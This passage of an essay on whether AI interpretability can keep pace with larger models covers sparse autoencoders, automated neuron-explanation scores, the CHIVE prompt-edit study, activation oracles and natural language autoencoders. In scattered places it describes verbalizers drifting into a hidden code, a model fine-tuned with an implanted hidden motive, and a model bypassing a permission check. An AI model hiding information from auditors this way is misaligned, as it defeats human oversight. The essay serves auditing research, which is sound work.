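About 35% of the latents in larger dictionaries were novel by this test. The other 65% included many latents that both dictionaries had, as well as those that came from splitting. In the comparison above, 879 latents in the larger dictionary resembled something in the smaller one, which had 768. If each of those 768 had at least one counterpart, splitting explains only about 111 of the extra latents, and the other 657 were novel. So doubling a very small dictionary seems to have added mostly new latents.

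The balance could be quite different with millions of latents. Bussmann and Leask tested only GPT-2 small and a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and they admit that the 0.7 threshold was somewhat arbitrary. A commenter on their post added that any single dictionary probably splits some concepts too finely and has no latent for others because they are too rare.

Weekdays are also awkward because, as another commenter noted, the seven days appear to lie around a ring in a plane, which lets a model count forwards and backwards through the week. On that view, the model has a single two-dimensional feature for the position in the week, rather than one feature for weekdays in general or seven for the separate days. Michaud and colleagues call such features manifolds. An SAE may use many latents to represent this one ring, as with the circle in their example.

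How much this inflates the count depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss from one manifold falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when an SAE spends $m$ latents on it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, extra latents on the same manifold soon stop paying off, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If $\beta$ is smaller, common manifolds keep absorbing latents, and the number of features found by $N$ latents grows only as

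$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions. One of their estimates, which they call highly speculative, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34. With these values, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would find between 37 and 92 times as many features. This shortfall is much milder than in their simulation with 100 million latents, where nearly all the latents went to a single very common feature.

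It may not happen at all. Real features usually vary in strength as well as in position, like the artificial ones on which SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents. Those SAEs used about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along it, so a ring, which spans two dimensions, would take up four. The latent count would still overstate the number of features, but by a fixed factor for each such feature, however large the dictionary grew.

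Researchers can also look for the problem in real dictionaries, because if thousands of latents share a ring, neighbouring ones must point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues searched for such neighbours in several Gemma Scope dictionaries for a small Gemma 2 model. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a near-duplicate, and in the one they examined further, those duplicates were dead. This makes runaway duplication unlikely in that model. Larger models could have more manifolds, or more complicated ones, and would need the same check.

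### What the newer dictionaries make possible

Gao and colleagues needed access to OpenAI's models, but researchers can now run a similar comparison on open ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four depths in each model, the collection includes SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents, each trained to have roughly 10, 50 or 150 active latents per token. Because these SAE sizes and targets are the same for all five models, researchers can work out how many latents each model needs for a given error, and whether the answer changes when more latents may be active.

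McDougall and colleagues publish the curve of accuracy against sparsity for the 1-billion-parameter model. They hope others will find out how much SAEs miss and how much it matters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of instability in SAEs, has since used dictionaries from the collection on all five model sizes, so comparing the sizes is practical.

McDougall and colleagues penalised dense latents strongly enough to eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, which could distort the comparison between model sizes. If larger models have more of the structure that Sun and colleagues describe, these dictionaries would have a higher error on them for that reason alone.

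*Qwen-Scope* covers seven models. Its dictionaries for ordinary models are always 16 times as wide as the activation, so a larger model gets a larger dictionary, and equal errors wouldn't mean that the two models were equally hard to explain. But the collection also includes two models of different sizes whose dictionaries are equally large. Qwen3.5-2B is an ordinary model with 2 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion and is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of them on each token. Both have activations of 2,048 numbers and dictionaries with about 32,000 latents, 50 of them active.

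Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which may be harder to reconstruct regardless of their content. In this pair, the vectors are the same length even though one model has 17 times as many parameters, so length couldn't explain a much higher error in the larger model. The pair isn't perfectly matched, because the larger model has a different design and 40 layers instead of 24. The description of the SAEs' training also doesn't compare their errors.

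Google's researchers may not follow this up themselves. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

### Separating real growth from an artifact

Suppose someone repeats the GPT-4 experiment on open models and gets the same result. It would still have several possible causes, each of which predicts something different:

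| Why a larger model might need more latents | What researchers would see |
|---|---|
| It has more features | More distinct features that reappear in every training run |
| It uses more features at once | The difference shrinks when the SAE may use more active latents |
| Its features split or spread over more latents | More latents, but no more distinct features after merging related ones |
| It has more structure that isn't sparse | A higher floor that remains in the largest dictionaries |

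To tell these apart, researchers could start with models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same way. They would train dictionaries of several widths on each model, with several limits on the number of active latents, and repeat every run from different random starting points. They would then group latents that duplicate each other, divide one concept between them or share a manifold, and count only the groups that appear in most runs.

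The repetition matters because a dictionary can perform well without being reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on a hundredth of the usual data recovered 0.995 of a model's performance, compared with 0.997 for one trained on the full amount, and warns that SAEs with such similar performance may not have learned the same features. If two runs give equally good reconstructions from different latents, at least some of those latents depend on the run and not only on the subject model.

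Merging requires judgement, so the experiment also needs a case where researchers know the answer. They could add facts to the training text about, say, 10,000 fictional people with different jobs and home towns, and mention some of them far more often than others. They would then ask each model about these people and pick out the ones that every model describes correctly.

The models have learned the same facts about those people. If the larger models still need more latents to represent these facts, the extra latents are an artifact of the dictionary or reflect a more elaborate way of storing the same knowledge. If the number of latents for these facts stays the same while the total rises, the additional latents probably stand for things that only the larger models know. Researchers could check this by suppressing one of the new groups. Suppressing a group that stands for a fictional plumber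 should change answers to questions about her and little else, and the smaller models should be unable to answer those questions.

Such facts are simpler than most of what a model learns, and a feature for a plumber isn't much like a disposition to deceive. But the experiment would provide an estimate of $a$. If parameters grow as $C^{0.5}$, a hundredfold increase in parameters corresponds to 10,000 times as much compute. If distinct features also increased a hundredfold over that range, $a$ would be 0.5, as the growth model assumed. If they increased only tenfold, $a$ would be 0.25. With $b$ at 0.5 and no improvement in explainers, the share of compute needed to label the features would then fall by about two-thirds with each hundredfold rise in $C$, for example from 1% to about 0.3%.

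## Whether explanations improve as the explaining model improves

In the growth model, the exponent $g$ stands for how much compute a better explainer saves on each explanation. The saving only counts if the explanations are correct, so researchers need a way to score them before they can tell whether stronger models write better ones. OpenAI's neuron-labelling project introduced such a score in May 2023, and much of the later work either uses it or tries to fix it.

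### From a neuron to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as the subject model. As Atkinson and Feucht describe in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the procedure had three steps for each neuron:

1. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short texts and recorded how strongly the neuron activated on each token. They showed GPT-4 the texts with the strongest activations and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
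2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions are useless.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to dogs, and the simulator applies this to a sentence of four tokens:

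| | The | dog | barked | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation $a$ | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Simulated activation $s$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 3 and the simulated ones 2.5. The score is

$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar a)(s - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar a)^2 \times \sum (s - \bar s)^2}} = \frac{50}{\sqrt{44 \times 75}} \approx 0.87$$

The description gets 0.87 even though it misses "barked" completely, because the largest values dominate a correlation.

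Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, measured how much its predictions of the next token changed, and compared this with the change from using the neuron's average activation every time:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with simulated activations}}{\text{average change with the neuron's average}}$$

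If the simulated activations change the predictions by 0.02 and the average changes them by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Three models, three trends

Bills and colleagues then varied the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model. Atkinson and Feucht summarise what happened:

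- Larger explainers wrote explanations that scored higher, but the scores rose slowly.
- Larger simulators were better at predicting activations, but they still hadn't reached human performance.
- Scores fell steeply as the subject model grew.

An explanation's score depends on how good the explanation is and on how well the simulator applies it, so an accurate explanation can score badly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) gave the same explanations to three simulators. The median score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a developer upgrades the explainer and the simulator together, part of any improvement in the score comes from the simulator.

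### Why larger models scored worse

OpenAI suggested that the method works poorly on larger models because later layers may be harder to explain. Scores in GPT-2 XL were lower in later layers, and larger models usually have more layers.

Superposition could also be responsible. To get around it, Bills and colleagues looked for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to match the simulation more closely, and repeated the process. At layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Because the researchers optimized the directions to score well, the experiment shows that GPT-4 can explain some directions in the layer, but not that most of what the layer represents is as easy to explain.

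SAE latents provide a fairer comparison, because SAE training doesn't reward latents for being easy to explain in words. Paulo and colleagues used a yes-or-no test on which random explanations scored about 0.51. Explanations of latents in Llama 3.1 8B had a median score of 0.81, while explanations of its neurons scored only 0.55, even when they counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. After the first few layers, latent scores also stopped changing with depth. This suggests neurons were a large part of the problem in 2023.

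Latents may be harder to explain in larger models. In a July 2024 write-up, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported lower scores for latents from Llama 3 8B than for latents from the much smaller GPT-2. The researchers couldn't tell whether the Llama latents needed more complex explanations or whether the dictionary used for Llama was too small relative to the model's activations. Gao and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-4.

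Scores could also fall because the method relies on describing the text that activates a neuron. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explainer describing a feature this way has to approximate the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard when the subject model is very capable. Suppose a feature activates whenever a mathematical proof contains a mistake. The explainer would have to find the mistakes itself. But the feature's effect might be simple, such as making the model more likely to write "however". The subject model would then get a low score because the explainer had to describe what activates the feature rather than its simpler effect.

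### Cheaper scores and a plateau

Paulo and colleagues wanted to explain millions of SAE latents, which made simulation too expensive. They reasoned that, because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, an explanation should above all predict when the latent is active at all. In their detection test, a scorer model uses the explanation to predict which of several excerpts activate the latent. In a stricter test called fuzzing, the scorer predicts whether the latent is active on highlighted tokens in the excerpts.

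With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, they estimate that scoring 100,000 latents would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation. Writing explanations for a million latents would cost only about $200. By these estimates, checking an explanation by detection, the cheapest of the three methods, still costs around thirty times as much as writing it.

People can't check explanations at this scale. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that it costs about $600 to have three people judge each of 50,000 images against the explanation for one neuron in a vision model. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so fuzzing and detection, which are cheaper than simulation, agreed with people about as well as it did.

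The researchers then compared explainers, with these median scores:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Scores rose when the Llama explainer grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added almost nothing. The researchers had developed their prompt for Llama, which may have held Claude back. Human explanations, which covered only 100 latents, scored about the same on the first two tests, so the task may be limiting the scores, not the models. Some latents may have no short explanation, or the excerpts may contain too little information. Each excerpt was only 32 tokens long, and showing the explainer 60 of them instead of 40 didn't help.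 All three models date from 2024, and today's explainers might do better if researchers gave them longer texts or let them run experiments.

Researchers can also improve explanations without using a larger model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI interpretability research organisation, had GPT-4o-mini write many descriptions of the same neuron and trained a small simulator to pick the best. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best description was that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned technical information. The researchers then trained explainers on the highest-scoring descriptions so that they would produce good ones more often.

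Choi and colleagues used this method on all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model for about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000 in total. The descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for human-written ones. The comparison somewhat favours the automated descriptions, because the pipeline picked each from 25 candidates using the same kind of score. An explainer with only 8 billion parameters did even better than the trained GPT-4o-mini.

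The best score also followed a nearly perfect power law in the number of candidates, so the researchers could predict how much the score would improve with more compute. If a higher score means a better explanation, then more compute can produce better explanations even with the same explaining model.

### What a high score can hide

Choi and colleagues chose descriptions by their scores on the 20 texts that activated a neuron most strongly, plus five random texts. They found that the behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites evidence that explanations based only on the strongest activations are also easy to manipulate.

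Paulo and colleagues report on a latent in Gemma 2 9B that activated most strongly on texts about buffers, things that separate or protect. The explainer described the latent that way. But it also activated, more weakly, on "buff" and the television character Buffy. An explanation based on the full range of activations mentioned these too, and its detection score was 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the first explanation.

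Using the full range doesn't always help. Another latent responded most strongly to food, often leftovers. Given examples from the full range, the explainer missed this pattern and produced a vague explanation about prepositions and articles. That explanation scored 0.54 on detection, barely better than chance, while the one based on the strongest examples scored 0.89.

An explanation can also be too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is just "the word stop", the simulator will predict activity on every "stop". The explanation still scores well if most of the test text activates the feature, because nearly every "stop" in that text follows "don't" or "won't".

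Detection and fuzzing include inactive text, but they make active text far too common. Paulo and colleagues scored each explanation on 100 excerpts that activated the latent and 100 that didn't, whereas most latents are active in less than 0.1% of text. Suppose a scorer using an explanation classifies 76% of each kind correctly, and the latent is active in 1,000 of a million excerpts. The scorer would correctly flag 760 of those but also flag 239,760 of the others, so only about 0.3% of the flagged excerpts would activate the latent.

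Real explanations probably do better than that on random text, which is usually unrelated to the latent. Telling a latent apart from its closest neighbours is harder, and Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant share of explanations failed this test. EleutherAI gave a model a latent's explanation and asked it to write ten sentences that should activate the latent. For a significant fraction of explanations, the sentences didn't activate it.

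Even an explanation that predicts every activation may leave out how the feature affects the model's output. EleutherAI describes a latent that was active on an apparently random mix of function words and punctuation but had a much clearer effect, making the model more likely to write "she", "her" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found a slight tendency for latents with low fuzzing scores to have effects that were easier to explain. They measured how easy an effect was to explain by strengthening the latent while the model was writing and testing whether a scorer then rated a description of the effect as more likely.

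Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), made the strongest case against the original scores. They treated each of GPT-4's explanations as a claim that a neuron activates on all text about a concept and no other text. They also tested whether changing the neuron altered how the model handled that concept. Even the top-scoring explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The all-or-nothing standard is strict, but the causal result is harder to dismiss because auditors mostly want to know what changing part of a model would do.

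### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, scored interpretability tools on whether they help someone predict a model's behaviour. In this work, published by Anthropic, they built a pipeline called CHIVE, which finds unexpected behaviour and then runs experiments to see what causes it:

1. A target model answers each of a set of prompts 30 times.
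2. An investigator model reads the answers and flags anything unexpected.
3. An investigator agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one per experiment, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Another model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers don't assume that CHIVE's written explanations are correct and use only the measured results of such edits.

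To evaluate a tool, the researchers gave an AI agent a transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a tool up to five times to read the target model's activations. The three tools were an SAE; an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into text. The researchers chose these tools because all three had helped auditors investigate specially fine-tuned models in earlier exercises.

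None of the tools gave better results than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor. It also held when the researchers changed the settings or tried to get the agents to use the tools better.

The tools sometimes helped the agents. In the coding example, the NLA's output suggested that Gemma was generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent see that the parameter names were the cause. But in other cases the output left out what mattered or misled the agent. If a tool corrects eight predictions out of 100 and makes eight others wrong, overall accuracy stays the same.

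Karvonen and colleagues also found that the tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The agent could usually see both in the transcript already, and still had to guess how they were connected. Stronger explainers may not solve this problem. They may learn more from a tool's output, but they can also learn more from a transcript, so a tool has to provide more information before it helps.

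The test doesn't cover everything auditors use these tools for. Most of the behaviours tested were fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer representations inside the model. Auditors also use the tools to find out what a model believed, often when they can't easily run the right experiment. But Karvonen and colleagues note that such findings often imply causal claims. If a tool suggests that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check, that is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it thought bypassing it was illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as merely suggestive, and I think the results justify that.

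Two Qwen models trained on measured outcomes learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also improved on a test they hadn't been trained on, in which the model has to say whether it would answer differently if a hint were removed from the prompt. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. These results suggest that training on measured outcomes can improve explainers, though correctly predicting the effect of a prompt edit doesn't explain the computation behind it.

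### Varying the explainer and the subject separately

To find out whether better explainers keep up with larger subject models, researchers would need to test every combination of the two on the same task. Bills and colleagues changed one model at a time, so their results don't show whether a stronger explainer helps more when the subject is harder. These invented figures show the share of correct predictions such an experiment might find:

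| | Small subject model | Large subject model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak explainer | 70% | 50% |
| Strong explainer | 80% | 65% |

The stronger explainer does better on both subject models, and its advantage is greater on the larger one. But accuracy still falls from 70% to 65% when a developer moves from the weak explainer and small subject to the strong explainer and large subject. If the strong explainer had scored 75% on the large subject, explanations would have improved despite the harder subject.

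A suitable task would be to predict how a model's output changes when researchers suppress a latent. They could measure the right answer directly, without relying on a scorer model. They would need dictionaries of similar quality for each subject model, and latents chosen at random instead of those that look easiest to explain. They should also include equal numbers of cases where the output changes and where it doesn't. Otherwise, if suppressing a single latent rarely affects a large model, an explainer could score well by always predicting no change.

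Each explainer should also attempt the task without the activations, as in CHIVE, to show how much of its accuracy comes from them. Researchers would then estimate $g$ by measuring how much compute each explainer needs to reach the same accuracy.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes the closest existing experiment. The researchers trained several explainer models on several subject models to describe features, identify which parts of the subject model affected its output, and identify which parts of the input did. On all three tasks, they found evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. A test of whether stronger models explain better would therefore have to separate that advantage from general ability, by also having a different but equally capable model explain the same subject.

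## Models trained to put activations into words

Some researchers train a language model to take in an activation and describe it in words, instead of labelling an SAE's latents. The describing model usually starts as a copy of the subject model, so a more capable subject model comes with a more capable describing model. This is the most direct form of the bootstrapping argument, and it works only if the describing model's skill grows at least as fast as the difficulty of interpreting the activations, and if its descriptions are true.

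### From patched activations to oracles

The earliest versions needed no extra training. In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, researchers copy an activation from a model while it reads a text. They then run a second prompt, such as "Explain the following in a few words: X", with the copied activation in place of the one at X. If the activation came from a sentence about Paris, the model may continue as though X were related to Paris. Models can do this to some extent without extra training, but training works much better, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

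LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the reader to answer questions about activations. To get activations for which they already know the answer, researchers give the subject model an instruction, such as building a paradox out of quantum mechanics, and record its activations during the conversation. The reader isn't given the instruction, but learns to answer that the assistant is presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

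Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added other kinds of training data, including classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation. Each addition improved the oracle's answers on tasks unlike those it had trained on. In one test, a model had to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal and the word from the model's activations.

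Other users had less success. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle scored 0.55 at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the model was about to solve an arithmetic problem, the oracle made up numbers. The oracle got some information from the activations, but not enough to be reliable. It did better at naming the next and previous tokens in a model's chain of thought, scoring 0.38 and 0.45, while an ordinary language model that saw the same tokens as text scored 0.30 and 0.20.

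An oracle's correct answers can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. If someone asks whether the subject model thinks a user is a doctor, the oracle might recover the phrase "my patients" and work out the answer itself, even if the subject model never drew that conclusion. The proposed remedies include giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions, and training it on text that the subject model wrote.

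### Whether a model reads itself best

Barez and colleagues define the "privileged access hypothesis" as the idea that, with suitable prompting or training, a model can report on its own intermediate computations better than an outsider could infer them from its behaviour.

The best evidence for self-knowledge in models comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which found that models explained themselves better than other models did, even more capable ones. Explainers also described features better the more they resembled the model being explained. This advantage may have little to do with self-knowledge. A copy's later layers already use the activations that its earlier layers produce, whereas a different model first has to learn to interpret them.

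*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage when models explained their answers in words. A separate model could predict a model's behaviour better from that model's own explanation than from another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that only the model being predicted could see, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had it too. However, Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models were no better at guessing their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at guessing another model's. Models therefore seem to have an advantage on some questions about themselves, but there is no sign yet of a general ability to introspect.

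If a copy of a model is best at describing that model's activations, auditors don't have to wait for a stronger model to explain them. But they then depend on a copy of a model whose honesty is in doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that a copy trained to convey everything in an activation may report honestly even if the original model would not. In one test, they trained a copy of a model with an implanted hidden motive, and the copy's descriptions mentioned the motive. This result is encouraging, but the training penalizes a copy only slightly for omitting something that makes up a small part of the activation.

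### How a natural language autoencoder works

A question can prompt an oracle to invent an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also shift an oracle's scores by about 10%. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic released in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two models:

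1. The verbalizer is a copy of the subject model. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with an activation $h$ in place of one of the words, and writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads the explanation and produces its best guess at the original activation, $AR(z)$.

The training score is the squared distance between the two:

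$$\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one explanation and (1, 0) from another. The squared error is 0.08 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the first. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's current explanations.

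Plain copies of the subject model can't do this, because the verbalizer was never trained on activations in place of words and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage the explanations imitate Claude's guesses, which it made from the text without access to the activations.

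The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer tries explanations and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller. This raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. FVE grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.6 between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, for example, it would reach about 0.7 at 100,000 steps.

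The reconstruction score doesn't require explanations to be in English. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its warm-start style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their passages. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing got steadily worse during training, and the researchers think a hidden code would probably appear with enough training. This could limit how far developers can improve NLAs by training them longer.

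### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the user mentioned vodka, but the word doesn't seem to have caused the switch. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne".

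They then examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language, and counted how often the explanations named each language. The explanations persistently named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, and rarely named other foreign languages. The model seemed to have concluded that the user's first language was not English.

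This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to look for faint signs of a foreign speaker and reply in that speaker's language. The researchers searched the data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies.

It is a good result because the confirmation didn't depend on the NLA. A careful engineer might have suspected mismatched data anyway, but the explanations showed what kind of mismatch to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way, to generate hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. Those other means would also have to keep pace with models.

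### Readers of larger models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.6, and tested them in five settings where the researchers could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, but sometimes only a little. The Opus NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

The Opus version had a lower FVE than the two Haiku versions throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The researchers chose a different training budget and settings for each NLA, and they say it isn't a controlled comparison across model sizes, so the Opus version's better test results may not be due to its size.

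Even a controlled comparison with this outcome could support either side. Suppose an activation in a small model contains 10 facts and its NLA reports 8 of them, while an activation in a large model contains 20 and its NLA reports 13. The large model's NLA would do better on most tests of particular facts, even though coverage had fallen from 80% to 65%. Its lower FVE would be consistent with this drop in coverage, but also with too little training.

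Results from outside Anthropic tentatively support the optimists. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication from summer 2026, trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, but only 7.6% of its claims fitted the text. The Opus 4.6 version had a lower FVE, 0.61, but 64% of its claims about a text's theme were right, as were 28% of those about named things such as people and places and 24% of those about details. NLAs may make more accurate claims when they are built on larger models. But the two NLAs compared here also had different training runs and different judges, and the replication used only a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own NLA for the same small model.

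*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether an NLA can reveal information a model has picked up but can't report. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better reading NLA explanations of its own activations than reading the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone.

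An auditor of a small model could therefore get the same information by giving the text to a stronger model. Auditors of the most capable model don't have this option, and an NLA would be most valuable to them. But the test doesn't work on that model, since a strong model can already report these attributes. To test an NLA there, researchers would have to find facts that a frontier model represents but can't state, and know the right answers themselves.

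NLAs can at least carry over from one version of a model to the next. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned descendants of its subject model, with little loss of FVE. Anthropic usually starts from an early snapshot of a Claude model and has seen its NLAs transfer well to related versions, though it hasn't studied this carefully. Like model diffing, this reuse shortens the lag mainly within a family of models.

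### Rebuilding an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding an activation from an NLA's text doesn't show that the text correctly describes what the activation represents or does. It shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, the library code on a book's spine is enough to find the book but may tell a reader nothing true about its contents.

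In the replication on Qwen2.5-7B, one NLA had a warm start that used false statements from Claude about each snippet instead of Claude's best guesses. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the normal NLA's 0.70, although only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less accurate, with the share that fitted the text falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end.

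Training did remove some errors. In another run, Claude ended every warm-start explanation with the claim that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation. If the verbalizer always wrote "cats" for dogs and "dogs" for cats, the reconstructor could learn the swap and reconstruct the activations just as accurately.

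The reconstructor may not need most of the explanation. Even when Claude invented everything else, it almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA that kept only the final passage of its explanation, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and got 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. Quoted text alone can score about as well as some NLAs, so an FVE of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence that the rest of an explanation is true.

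*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and getting its details right. It used the reconstructor from one released NLA to test whether the NLA's explanations came closer to the real activation than alternative explanations did. The original explanation came closer than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim altered, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original came closer only 60.2% of the time.

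The second test used only 35 conversations, so that figure is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The design also depends on everything in the original explanation being true. NLAs often get details wrong, so some of the claims were probably false before they were altered. In those cases neither version should have scored higher, which would push the result towards 50%. The experiment still supports the general point that training rewards an explanation for distinguishing one activation from another, but never for ruling out a false description of the same activation.

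### Checks on individual claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false claims confabulations. They found that the rate of confabulation was substantial and stayed roughly flat through training. Most confabulations were related to the text's subject. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA falsely claimed that the text mentioned a particular set of royal annals. The researchers tried three ways of telling true claims from false ones.

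The first is recurrence. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Suppose a quarter of detailed claims are true, and that 60% of the true ones recur but only 20% of the false ones do. Keeping only the recurring claims would then double the share that are true, but only to half. Mistakes can also recur because neighbouring tokens have related activations.

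The second test is to delete a claim from the text and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, as it should if the claim reflects something in the activation. On average, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

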